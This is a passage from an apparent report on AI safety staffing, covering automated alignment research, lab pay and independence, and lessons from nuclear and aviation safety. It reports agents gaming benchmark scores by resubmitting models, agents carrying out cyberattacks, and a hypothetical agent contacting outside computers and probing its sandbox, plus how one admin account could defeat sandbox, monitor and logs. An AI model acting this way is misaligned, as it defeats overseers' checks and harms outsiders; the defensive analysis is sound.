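Some of these adjustments help less than they seem to. A fellow who returns to finish a doctorate may only be postponing her job search. The 25% growth already includes new organisations, so the last row should include only those that nobody would otherwise have founded. The larger number of existing posts is quite plausible, though, because McAleese's critics thought he had missed many people in universities and at the labs.

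MATS's alumni figures also suggest that the estimate of 275 openings is too low. If 75% of the 360 fellows MATS could train in a year found work in the field, as its earlier alumni did, they would take 270 of those openings and leave five for everyone else, including the fellows Anthropic hires. Either there are more openings than estimated, or recent fellows will be less likely to find such work than earlier ones, or both.

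Even under the more generous assumptions, there are almost two fellows for each post. If half of the posts require someone senior, nearly four fellows compete for each of the rest, along with doctoral students, software engineers and fellows from previous years. The ratio of eight to one is too pessimistic, but the field seems to be training more people than it can currently employ.

### Whether newcomers will become the missing seniors

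Supporters of more training reply that every senior researcher was once a junior one. If programmes took fewer people now, the field would have fewer potential supervisors in 2030. An entrant can be worth training even if her first job would otherwise have gone to someone equally good, because the field may need both of them later. But she has to find a way to stay in research until then, which is hard to do for four years without a suitable job.

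Some newcomers create jobs instead of competing for them. MATS reports that 10% of its alumni from before 2025 founded safety organisations, and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, grew out of the programme. A successful founder can employ several people who would otherwise still be looking for work. But founders also need experienced staff and usually grants. Zurek points out that incubators and funders look for credibility, which people mostly earn through research, and this tends to exclude people whose main talent is management. She guesses that at most a few dozen safety organisations are founded each year and that perhaps only a handful achieve much, but she found no data on either point.

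The reply justifies continuing to train newcomers, but it is a weaker argument for expanding every kind of programme, because an introductory course doesn't teach people to supervise research. Employers told MATS Research that even a three-month project is often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from someone who does well only under close supervision. Longer fellowships, training for research managers and programmes for mid-career professionals would do more to help people at the later stages, where they seem to get stuck. Zurek reaches a similar conclusion, and would still support new programmes that drew on more experienced people or filled a specific gap in hiring.

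### Whether employers look in the right places

Another criticism is that employers cause part of the shortage. If a job attracts hundreds of applicants but goes unfilled, there may have been no suitable candidate, but the employer may instead have failed to work out what the job required or to recognise relevant experience from another industry. Of the 69 June vacancies, 58 stated no minimum experience, so an outsider would often have had to guess how much was enough.

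Commenters on *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* were astonished by Zurek's claim that almost no pools of experienced "fieldbuilders", the people who recruit and organise newcomers to a field, existed outside the AI safety community. They pointed to the environmental, labour and religious movements, and to the Sierra Club, an American environmental group with about four million members and chapters in every state. Zurek conceded part of the criticism, answering that such people exist but share no job title or professional community through which an employer could reach them. Employers who can't find people need better recruiters, and another fellowship for graduates won't help them much.

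How far outsiders can fill the gap depends on the job. An accountant can do most of her work without understanding AI alignment. Someone who decides which researchers to admit to a fellowship, or which projects to fund, needs to know the field well. People disagree about whether a capable professional can learn enough in weeks or would need much longer. An organisation that hires an outsider for such a post also takes on some of the supervision it was trying to avoid.

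The employers BlueDot interviewed welcomed experience from elsewhere, but those MATS interviewed most trusted people they or their colleagues had worked with. A hospital administrator or an aerospace engineer, however good, has no colleague in AI safety to vouch for her. Some of MATS's interviewees suggested four-week work trials, which could assess four or five times as many candidates as a three-month fellowship. These trials would give outsiders a chance to prove themselves, though experienced people with jobs and families may not be able to take a month off. Interviewees also suggested structured assessments from mentors, but these would mostly help people who had already completed a fellowship.

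The critics are probably right about operations, management and communications, where other industries have many experienced people. Their argument is less convincing for research leadership, because few people anywhere have supervised alignment research and better job advertisements won't increase that number.

### Whether AI can do the research instead

The shortage would matter less if AI systems could do the research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried this at Anthropic because they thought a lack of human researchers was holding alignment back. They asked nine Claude agents to train a strong model using only a weaker model's unreliable labels. A score of 0 meant that the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 meant that it did as well as if it had learned from correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning published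 methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000. But when the team applied one of the agents' best ideas to a production model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

In August 2026, a broader study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), covered ten known problems, such as deception, agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs, and obeying instructions hidden in a document. On each problem, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, propose a training method and use it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes. A separate program then scored the trained model on benchmarks whose questions the agents never saw. Another copy of Claude checked the code beforehand, to stop the agents from training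 on benchmark data or copying the behaviour of a stronger model.

The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (1 − original score)

For example, a model that improves from 0.60 to 0.90 closes 75% of the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares across three to five benchmarks. This mean drops to zero if the model's score fails to improve on even one benchmark. The evaluation also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematical ability, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

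The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures. The improvements carried over to a benchmark that the agents hadn't been told about, and to models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, the team recruited 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety and gave them up to eight hours to develop a proposal. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

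Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which would have benefited from luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero, so the agents had little to beat. According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and people closed 20%, but the human figure is an average over six researchers. The agents' best method on that problem was only 20% better than the best human proposal.

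Even so, an agent's use of the model cost only about $4 an hour, while the human researchers earned $150. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, not counting the hardware for training, compared with $1,200 for one person's eight hours. Starting the agents from a human idea made no difference to their results, so they may not need an experienced researcher to choose their direction on problems like these.

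People still had to decide which failures mattered, build benchmarks to measure them and choose which of the model's other abilities to protect. An agent of this kind has no score to improve when a failure is too new or too rare for anyone to have built a benchmark. People also have to check for cheating, which the team found in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most cases, the agent had resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. Chen and colleagues envision people choosing the tests, agents searching for promising methods and people refining those methods.

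Research is harder for the agents when there is no score for them to raise. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished conference papers, one on the personas that language models can adopt and the other on how to detect that a model's data has changed. Each agent worked on one question and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and hardware for experiments. The original authors graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission and rejected both, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

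The agents did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments, and the authors thought that their opening hypotheses were reasonable. But the agents did poorly once those hypotheses ran into difficulty. In the personas project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. In the other project, the agent tried six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, mostly after weak tests on artificial data. It then argued that no such method could work. AI reviewers repeatedly rejected the drafts, and the agents added caveats instead of running the better experiments they needed. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. A repeat of the second project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way, except that it used up its budget in just over two days.

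Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and might have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team have publicly doubted that AI will soon improve itself without limit. Still, Opus 4.8 succeeded in one study and failed in the other, so the type of task probably explains much of the difference. Neither study settles what newer models can do, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat theirs with several of them.

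Their agents failed at the tasks employers want senior people for: recognising that an experiment is too weak to settle anything, abandoning a bad approach while there is still time, and knowing which criticism matters most. Anyone supervising the agents would have to do these things, and would need enough experience to reject a paper that looked thorough.

Alignment results are also hard to check. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that some judgments have no clear standard and that people make systematic mistakes about them. One is whether a good score on an honesty test means that a powerful model would behave well when it mattered. Another is how to combine evidence. If three tests each have a 10% chance of wrongly passing a dangerous model, the chance that all three pass it is 0.1% if their errors are independent, but could be as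 high as 10% if they rest on the same mistaken assumption. AI agents with the same training may share mistakes more often than human researchers do, and training them to win human approval may leave mainly the errors that people don't notice. This argument concerns future systems and isn't tested by the experiments above, but it suggests that people will still need to check the evidence when agents produce most of it.

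Automation therefore replaces junior staff more easily than senior staff. MATS Research's interviewees had already noticed that experienced engineers got more out of AI tools, because they could recognise badly designed code that beginners accepted. They expected demand for junior technical staff to fall within two to five years. If agents take over the routine experiments, each senior researcher will be able to direct more work, but juniors will lose much of the practice that taught them to judge that work. Employers who want supervisors in 2030 may have to pay juniors for work that an agent could do more cheaply, or teach them through the tasks that remain, such as designing evaluations and checking agents' results.

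## Working inside a lab or outside it

A researcher who can choose good problems and supervise other people will probably have several job offers, perhaps from a frontier lab's safety team, a government institute, a non-profit or a university. These employers differ in pay, in the models and computing power they offer, and in how freely she can publish or criticise. Her choice also affects other people, because somebody else will often take the job she turns down.

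### What the employers pay

Job advertisements are the best public evidence on pay. OpenAI's *Head of Preparedness* runs the company's safety framework, including the tests and safeguards that inform its decisions to launch a model. Fortune (2025) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned applicants that the role would be "a stressful job".

OpenAI also recruits for both the capabilities and safety sides of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps build a more capable successor, which then does the same. Its *Research Engineer / Research Scientist / AI Systems Engineer, RSI* role is for people who build systems to automate the company's research. Its *Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Safety* role is for someone who works on keeping such systems under control, for example by testing whether monitors would catch a model scheming against them. Anthropic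 similarly recruits for safety with *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* and for capabilities with *Research Engineer, Pretraining*.

Outside the labs, the Berkeley non-profit METR measures what AI models can do and how dangerous they might be. It advertised a *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* role for people who run tests on new models, and a *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics* role for people who investigate incidents. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) advertised positions on its *Misuse Red Team* for researchers who attack labs' safeguards to find weaknesses.

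| Employer | Work | Advertised yearly salary |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Head of preparedness | $555,000 |
| OpenAI | Safety of self-improving AI | $380,000–$500,000 |
| OpenAI | Building AI that automates research | $295,000–$445,000 |
| Anthropic | Alignment research | $350,000–$500,000 |
| Anthropic | Pre-training new models | $350,000–$850,000 |
| METR | Running evaluations | $286,000–$503,000 |
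| METR | Investigating incidents | $402,000–$579,000 |
| UK AISI | Attacking safeguards | £65,000–£145,000 |

The pay range for OpenAI's safety post was $295,000 to $445,000 in May 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's $445,000 Job Seeks 'Tasteful And Strategic' Talent to Solve AI Problems*, and had risen to $380,000 to $500,000 by October. This doesn't show that OpenAI values safety work above capabilities work, because the company seems to use the same few pay bands for both. Two other OpenAI jobs had the earlier range: *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations*, a safety job, and *Research Engineer/Research Scientist, RL/Reasoning*, a capabilities job. In June, OpenAI was already offering the higher range for a research post outside its safety teams.

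At Anthropic, the top of the pay range for pre-training is 70% higher than the top of the range for alignment. But the pre-training range, $350,000 to $850,000, is so wide that it probably covers several levels of seniority, and in January Anthropic advertised another model-training job at only $340,000 to $425,000. The labs may pay their most valuable capabilities staff much more than their safety staff, but a handful of job advertisements isn't enough evidence to establish that.

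METR's *Careers* page promises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs", and the table supports this. The labs also give their employees shares, which METR, as a non-profit, can't do. They don't advertise the size of these grants, so the difference in pay could be far larger than the salaries suggest. METR's salaries are also expensive for donors. Before any other costs, $10 million would pay one incident investigator for about 20 years at the middle of METR's range, or one independent researcher for about 65 years at the lowest salary in MATS's residency.

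UK AISI pays far less than OpenAI. Its top salary is £145,000, made up of £74,605 in base pay and a £70,395 technical allowance, plus a pension contribution of 28.97% of base pay, or about £21,600. The bottom of OpenAI's May range, which IBTimes UK converted to £233,000, is about 40% more than that salary and pension combined. But UK AISI's technical staff include people who used to work at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so some researchers must care about more than pay.

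### Access to models and independence

A lab's safety researchers can work on models that nobody outside has seen, and can sometimes change how the company trains them. Anthropic's safety researchers assess new models before release and train language models to subvert the company's own safety techniques, to test how well those techniques work. OpenAI's preparedness researchers examine large amounts of real use for signs of misalignment and use what they learn to build controls for the company's products. In exchange for this access, researchers at labs accept that their employer can set their priorities and decide which results to publish.

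UK AISI's researchers get early access to models from several companies, whereas lab employees mostly work with their own company's. The institute also offers them plenty of computing power, opportunities to publish and freedom from "product pressure". Its misuse team reports its findings to the labs and to British officials. The team can show that a safeguard fails, but the lab's staff have to fix it.

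Government jobs have their own restrictions. UK AISI can employ people of almost any nationality in technical posts, but its misuse team strongly prefers applicants eligible for a counter-terrorism check, which usually requires at least two years of recent residence in Britain, according to UK AISI's *Careers*. This makes it harder for the team to recruit established researchers directly from California.

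METR has started sending its own staff to work inside a frontier lab for up to several weeks, usually in a small group. They either reconstruct what happened in an incident or test the lab's systems for monitoring AI agents by attacking them, and they write up their findings for the lab's board, governments and the public. An agent can take tens of thousands of actions in a single incident, too many to read by hand, so METR wants recruits who can build AI tools to sort through the records.

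This arrangement gives METR's researchers much of the knowledge an employee would have, but no shares in the lab. But METR presumably needs each lab's agreement to get in, and it presents itself as a partner that labs can trust with confidential information. Researchers who hope to be invited back therefore have some reason to be tactful. METR also concedes that it can't yet run evaluations with the speed, scale and reliability that a formal role in regulation would require.

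Universities usually give researchers the most freedom to choose a question and publish the answer. But academics rarely have a lab's computing power or access to its unreleased models, so a university suits a theorist better than someone who wants to test a safeguard on the newest system. Researchers weigh these advantages differently, and Daniel Murfet left for a non-profit even though he had academic freedom and a permanent job.

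### Competition for staff

Labs recruit safety researchers from one another. Andrea Vallone spent three years at OpenAI, where she founded the Model Policy team and led research on how chatbots should respond to users who show signs of emotional dependency or mental illness. She then joined Anthropic's alignment team, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*. Her new manager, Jan Leike, had also left OpenAI for Anthropic.

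Dylan Scandinaro moved in the opposite direction. He was on a safety team at Anthropic until OpenAI made him head of preparedness in February 2026, Tang (2026) reports in *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic*.

Neither move added anyone to the field. The moves may still have helped, if Scandinaro can do more at OpenAI than he could at Anthropic or if each company learned something from its new employee. Competition for researchers can also raise pay, mostly for people who already do safety research. Higher pay enlarges the field only if it attracts researchers from other work or keeps some who would have left. It also makes hiring harder for non-profits and government institutes that can't match it.

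New employers may recruit different people. In October 2026 Seed, the research unit of TikTok's owner ByteDance, announced an Alignment & Preparedness team with ten vacancies in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, California. *The Paper*, a Chinese state-backed newspaper, called Seed the first frontier lab in China to set up a separate safety and alignment department, according to Tech Times UK's *TikTok Owner ByteDance Launches Global Hiring Drive for AI Safety Experts* (2026). Seed wants the team to test agents in simulated environments, monitor and explain models' behaviour, and address chemical, biological and nuclear risks. Hiring in Beijing could bring in researchers who want to stay there and may never have considered a job at an American lab in San Francisco.

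Ten people would be a substantial team for this field, since McAleese counted only 15 full-time safety staff at OpenAI in 2025. Seed has promised them about as much computing power as the teams developing its best models. Outsiders can't yet tell whether it will keep that promise when the teams need the same machines.

Demand for researchers is less steady at UK AISI, even though it is well funded. Its misuse team accepted applications from junior as well as senior researchers, which is unusual because so few advertisements in the field are aimed at beginners. After applications closed on 30 September, however, the institute's careers page listed no open technical research posts.

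### The argument for joining a lab

The main argument for joining a lab is that people have to build safeguards where the models are trained. An outside researcher can invent a better training method, but she can't add it to a lab's next training run and may not learn whether it works on a large commercial model. Wen and colleagues could try their agents' idea on a production model because they worked at Anthropic.

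A lab employee can also influence a decision while it is still open. OpenAI expects its head of preparedness to make sure test results directly inform launches. More junior staff have less authority, and OpenAI tells applicants for its self-improvement safety post that they will sometimes need to win colleagues' support. A researcher who can't persuade the engineers may have little more influence inside the company than outside it.

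OpenAI's advertisement suggests that it asked for "tasteful and strategic" people because the job involves preparing for dangers that don't exist yet. The researcher can't wait for evidence to show her which dangers matter, so she needs good judgment to choose between, say, improving the monitoring of agents and finding ways to verify a future agreement on AI safety. IBTimes UK repeated a more dramatic suggestion, that OpenAI wanted staff who could raise alarms diplomatically, but the advertisement supports this less well.

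### Who would take the job instead

A researcher who is deciding whether to join should compare two futures, one in which she takes the job and one in which she doesn't. Suppose that the lab would otherwise hire its second choice. The difference she makes is then:

effect of joining = (her work at the lab − the second choice's work at the lab) + (the second choice's work elsewhere − her work elsewhere)

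The table gives invented scores for the safety value of this work. She would score 10 at the lab and 6 at a non-profit. The figures in brackets are for the second choice.

| What would happen to the second choice | Total if she joins | Total if she declines | Effect of joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the lab job well (8); otherwise works elsewhere in safety (3) | 13 | 14 | −1 |
| Does the lab job well (8); otherwise leaves the field (0) | 10 | 14 | −4 |
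| Does the lab job badly (4); otherwise works elsewhere in safety (3) | 13 | 10 | +3 |
| Isn't good enough to hire, so the job stays empty; works elsewhere in safety either way (3) | 13 | 9 | +4 |

In the top two rows, she is the better candidate and would achieve more at the lab than at the non-profit, but she does more good by turning the job down. The lab loses only two points by hiring the other person, while the non-profit loses six without her.

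The answer therefore depends on how hard the job is to fill. Experienced people are scarce, so if a senior researcher turns the job down, the lab may end up with a much weaker candidate or nobody. A junior researcher is probably easier to replace, but she may have no other offer in the field. If so, her work elsewhere scores 0, and the top two rows become +5 and +2. Taking the lab job is then better for safety, as long as the job itself does some good.

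### Three objections to joining

Safety work can speed up capabilities. OpenAI's *Researcher, Pretraining Safety* post is for a team that aims to build "safer, more capable base models". OpenAI's reasoning team, which produced its o1 and o3 models, tells applicants that they will advance both alignment and capabilities. Even a safeguard that doesn't make a model more capable can help a company grow. Mandeep Singh, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, told Tang that Anthropic's attention to guardrails had helped it win business customers. The company can spend some of the revenue from those customers on training its next model.

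A researcher does little extra harm by accepting a job at an AI lab if the candidate the lab would otherwise have hired would have sped up its work just as much. But the same reasoning reduces the good she can claim, because that candidate might have built the same safeguards too.

The balance is better in jobs that let a safety-minded recruit choose her own projects. OpenAI gives the person in its self-improvement safety post a broad aim and expects them to decide what to work on. Someone who cared less about safety might choose projects that mainly made the models more useful. On the reasoning team, the safety-minded recruit would probably spend most of her time on whatever the team was already building.

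A second worry is that a respected researcher makes a company look safer than it is. IBTimes UK observed that a credible safety operation could help OpenAI with investors as it prepared to go public. A junior engineer has almost no effect on a company's reputation, but a well-known researcher might, and the person hired in her place might be less famous. She is also more likely to have the authority to change what the company does, so the people with the most to offer a lab are often those whose names are most useful to it. She could reduce the problem by agreeing in advance on the access and authority she needs, and leaving if the company doesn't provide them.

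Shares may also encourage a researcher to stay at the company. Technology companies usually hand them over in instalments, so an employee who leaves early gives up the rest. Suppose a researcher receives $1.2 million in shares over four years. She would lose $900,000 if she resigned after one year, but only $24,000 if she argued for a delay that lowered the company's value by 2%. Her shares give her a much stronger reason to stay than to keep quiet in any one argument, although she may keep quiet anyway if she thinks she could lose her job for speaking up.

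Anthropic offers to match some donations of shares, which may appeal to people who plan to give most of their money away. The matching doesn't remove the conflict of interest, because a researcher who expects to fund good causes with her shares still benefits when the company's value rises.

The lab's second choice would receive shares too, so her refusal wouldn't make the safety team any more independent. But it would keep one more qualified person outside the company who could criticise it without losing money. This is important when few outsiders understand the systems well enough to investigate them, though it matters less if she would join another lab instead.

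### Recruits' motives

People's views of the danger also affect whether they do safety research at all. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who had worked at the safety organisations FAR.AI and Redwood Research, quit his safety job in late 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He expects current methods to be enough, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. He argues that models learn a good deal about human values from human writing, and that they improve gradually, so developers can learn from their mistakes. He doesn't expect any single new model to give its owner a decisive advantage.

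David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has also become more optimistic. In January 2026 he cut his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming alignment research makes no further progress.

Other researchers think the hardest part is still to come. Leike says alignment researchers are working "on easy mode", because current models aren't really superhuman. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, reports that basic methods for supervising stronger models have worked better than he expected, but he thinks many will break down once models are far more capable than people. Leike leads a team that is hiring, so he has an interest in saying that work remains, but Greenblatt, who works outside the labs, has a similar concern. Garriga-Alonso's evidence comes from models that people can still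 mostly check, so it can't settle what will happen when they no longer can.

Whether someone should stay also depends on how much they think people can reduce the risk, not just on how high it is. A researcher who puts the risk at 6% and thinks the field could halve it has a much stronger reason to stay than one who puts it at 50% but thinks nobody can reduce it. Greenblatt believes that the risk depends heavily on how hard people try to reduce it, which would make the work worth doing even on Dalrymple's lower estimate.

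Pessimism can also lead people out of the labs. Someone who believes no company can safely build much more powerful AI may refuse to help any of them, even by making their products safer. She might still do safety work for a government or a non-profit, so the field doesn't necessarily lose a researcher. An optimist who leaves because he thinks the problem is nearly solved has less reason to take another safety job.

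Nobody seems to have published figures on whether the AI incidents of 2026 attracted recruits or put them off, but the incidents did change whom employers wanted. After agents carried out cyberattacks lasting several days on labs' own infrastructure and on outside organisations, METR began looking for people who had investigated serious security breaches. It would also welcome experience from the official bodies that investigate transport and chemical accidents. People with these backgrounds may never have considered a career in AI safety.

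OpenAI offered higher pay in October than in May. This could mean that recruits had become harder to find, or that the company wanted someone more senior. MATS could provide better evidence, because it closed applications for its January 2027 programme after METR had begun recruiting investigators. If MATS published the number and quality of applicants for that round and for summer 2026, outsiders could see whether interest had risen or fallen, although changes in pay and publicity would make the cause uncertain. The labs could also publish the share of candidates who turned down their job offers, and the reasons they gave.

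## The case for safety engineering from nuclear power and aviation

David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he led the drafting of its current safety framework and oversaw the safety reports on 12 launches. On 3 October 2026 The Atlantic published his essay *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*, which argues that frontier labs should run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, where slow planning and several layers of protection keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. According to extracts in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, Robinson had never, as far as he knew, met a colleague with experience making aircraft fly safely or preventing reactor meltdowns.

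Robinson demanded that AI companies rely more on the safety expertise that other fields already have. He also demanded new science, before anyone builds much more capable systems, to ensure that those systems choose safely when nobody is watching. An airline's safety manager could help a lab with everyday precautions soon after arriving, but would have nothing special to offer on the science.

David Robinson mainly criticized OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards as problems emerge, as described in The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. He thinks this worked for chatbots but doesn't work for agents that act in the world. In a radio interview, WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he gave the example of an aircraft mechanic who has slept badly and ticks the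 wrong box. Airlines have fail-safes that catch the error before anyone gets hurt, and Robinson said the labs don't yet have similar infrastructure.

Joshua Achiam, a former colleague of Robinson's who still works at OpenAI, replied that the core of this criticism was "substantial and correct". He agreed that AI safety had not adopted enough professional safety engineering, and said that practices good enough for the models of 2025 could no longer prevent serious incidents. Achiam's reply supports Robinson's demand for outside expertise, but not necessarily Robinson's view that the culture is broken.

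OpenAI answered that it was making sure its models didn't become more capable than it could safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*, relayed some measures the company gave Bloomberg: tighter security in its research and testing systems, more work with outside testers and better live monitoring. These could be useful, but they leave open whether OpenAI will hire people from aviation or nuclear power, and who inside the company can stop a launch.

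Robinson is neither a programmer nor a data scientist, according to Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff*. He ran the team that explained OpenAI's models and their risks to outsiders, so he is a good witness to how the company prepared its launches but less of an authority on what alignment research can achieve. He also worked at only one lab, though Mowshowitz says that, to his knowledge, Anthropic and Google don't hire such safety specialists either.

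### Layers of defence

Nuclear engineers assume that any single protection will sometimes fail, so they put several between the hazard and the public. In a typical water-cooled reactor, metal tubes hold the fuel, a steel vessel and its pipework enclose the tubes, and a concrete building encloses the vessel. If one barrier leaks, the next should hold the radioactive material. An AI lab could similarly protect against a misbehaving agent by giving it only the permissions its task requires, running it in a sandbox, monitoring its actions, keeping someone on duty who can stop it, and rehearsing how to warn outsiders if it gets out.

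As with Bowkis and colleagues' three safety tests, extra layers help much less when they share a weakness. Engineers can allow for this with a simple formula, shown here for three layers:

chance that all three fail = βp + ((1 − β)p)³

Here p is the chance that any one layer fails, and β is the share of those failures that come from a common cause and so disable all three. Suppose p is 1%. If the layers are independent, β is zero and all three fail one time in a million. If β is 5%, they all fail about one time in 2,000, which is 500 times as often. A fourth layer with the same weakness would barely reduce that risk, but halving the number of common causes would roughly halve it.

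In a lab, the common cause might be an administrator's account that controls the sandbox, the monitor and the logs. An agent that obtained the password could defeat all three. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a review of what AI developers could learn from past disasters, warns that organisations often multiply small failure probabilities together and then ignore the tiny result. Those probabilities usually assume that people maintain the equipment properly. Redundancy also creates coordination problems, for instance when two reviewers each assume that the other has read an alert.

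### The habits of high-reliability organisations

High-reliability organisations run hazardous technology with very few serious accidents. The organisational researchers Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe describe five habits that these organisations share. The laboratory examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Habit | What people do | How it might look in a lab |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to small failures | Treat a minor fault or near miss as a possible sign of something worse | An agent tries a blocked web address and gets nowhere, and engineers still find out why it tried |
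| Reluctance to simplify | Look beyond the first convenient explanation | The team checks other runs before it blames "a badly configured test" |
| Sensitivity to operations | Keep track of how people are really doing the work today | Managers know which alarms the night shift has muted |
| Commitment to resilience | Practise containing failures and recovering from them | Staff rehearse cutting an agent off and rebuilding its machines |
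| Deference to expertise | Let the person who best understands the problem decide, whatever her rank | A network engineer decides whether the sandbox is secure, even if the research director disagrees |

Software companies already have counterparts to some of these habits. In "chaos engineering", operators deliberately break parts of a live system to see whether it recovers. In a "premortem", a team imagines that its project has failed and lists the likely reasons, which lets people voice doubts they might otherwise keep to themselves. A lab could hold a premortem for a training run in an afternoon.

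Attention to small failures is harder to keep up. An agent that fails to escape its sandbox has done no damage, so a busy team can easily take the attempt as proof that the sandbox works. Kroll and colleagues point out that disasters often develop over a long period, and that high-reliability organisations treat near misses as information about the system. These organisations also reward maintenance, which rarely earns an engineer as much credit as a new feature.

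The evidence for the five habits comes mainly from organisations that researchers chose because they were safe, and Kroll and colleagues draw most of their warnings from organisations that had disasters. We can't tell from either group how often rushed organisations avoid accidents or how often careful ones have them. The habits are sensible and cheap compared with the cost of training a model, but nobody has measured how much they would reduce accidents at an AI lab.

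### Reporting mistakes and stopping work

Managers can learn from small failures only if people report their own mistakes. American pilots and air traffic controllers can report errors in confidence to NASA, which doesn't regulate them and removes names before sharing the information. The aviation regulator generally won't penalise a pilot for accidentally breaking a rule if she reports it promptly, so she has little to lose by admitting an honest mistake. The protection doesn't cover crimes or deliberate violations.

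A lab could apply the same distinction. Suppose an engineer opens a network connection for a test and forgets to close it. If she expects a reprimand, she has good reason to close it quietly when she notices, and nobody will check whether an agent used it in the meantime. If she can report it without being punished, her colleagues can search the logs and make test connections expire automatically. But an engineer who knowingly broke the rules by disabling the monitor to meet a deadline should expect disciplinary action.

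Some people also need the authority to stop work themselves. On an American aircraft carrier, even a junior sailor on the flight deck can halt flight operations without asking a superior if she sees a danger. Before the Challenger disaster in 1986, engineers without such authority repeatedly warned that the cold increased the risk of failure, but pressure on managers at NASA and its contractor led them to approve the launch anyway.

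Kroll and colleagues argue that staff need more than permission to raise concerns. The organisation must also agree beforehand that certain concerns will be decisive, so that staff don't have to win the argument every time. This will sometimes be expensive. If pausing a training run costs $200,000 in idle hardware, and only one pause in 20 turns out to have been necessary, the lab spends $4 million for each necessary pause. Its executives may consider that cheap compared with an attack on another company, or they may want better alarms first. They should decide before the run starts, because a reviewer deciding during the run would be certain of the $200,000 cost but not of the attack.

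### A weekend alert, analysed with STPA

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) with John Thomas to find hazards in complex systems. Older methods mostly trace accidents to a broken part or human error. STPA also covers accidents in which every part works as designed but the parts interact badly. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) sets out STPA's four steps and adapts them to AI.

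Suppose a lab spends three weeks using reinforcement learning to train a model as an agent that can write and run code. The agent downloads software through a proxy, a server that should pass on only approved requests. At 2 a.m. on a Saturday, the monitoring system raises an alert because the agent has used the proxy to contact an unknown computer. The reviewer on duty reads the alert within ten minutes and considers it serious. Only the research director can stop the run, and she doesn't see the reviewer's message until 8 a.m. on Monday, so the agent keeps running for 54 hours after the alert.

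**Step 1. Losses and hazards.** If analysts had studied this arrangement in advance, they would first have listed the losses the lab wanted to prevent, such as damage to other people's computers, theft of the model's weights and wasted training time. They would then have identified hazards, meaning states of the system that could lead to those losses. One hazard is that the agent can reach computers outside the sandbox. Another is that the run continues while nobody knows whether the sandbox is secure. They would also have drawn a boundary around what the lab can control, which includes its own network and staffing but not the security of a stranger's server.

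The listed losses conflict, because stopping the run protects outsiders but wastes training time. Executives must therefore state in writing, before the run begins, that preventing harm to outsiders takes priority over the training schedule.

In the second step, the analysts draw a diagram of the control structure, which shows who or what controls each part of the system. Lines going down represent control actions, such as starting a run, and lines going up represent feedback, such as an alert. Executives set the research director's deadlines, the director starts and stops the run, and the training software gives the agent its tasks and rewards. The monitor sends alerts to the reviewer. The reviewer can only send a message up to the director, so no line goes down from her to the run.

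Each person's job may look reasonable on its own, and the gap becomes obvious only in the diagram. Anyone who receives urgent alerts must therefore be able to pause the run or reach someone at any hour who can.

**Step 3: unsafe control actions.** The analysts work out how each control action could create a hazard. It can do so in four general ways, shown here for "pause the run".

| How the action becomes unsafe | Example |
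|---|---|
| Nobody takes it when it is needed | The director doesn't pause the run while an alert about outside contact is unresolved |
| Someone takes it and it creates a hazard | The pause shuts down the monitor but leaves the agent's programs running |
| Someone takes it too early, too late or in the wrong order | The director pauses the run on Monday, after the agent has copied files to the unknown computer |
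| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The team restarts the run before anyone has fixed the proxy |

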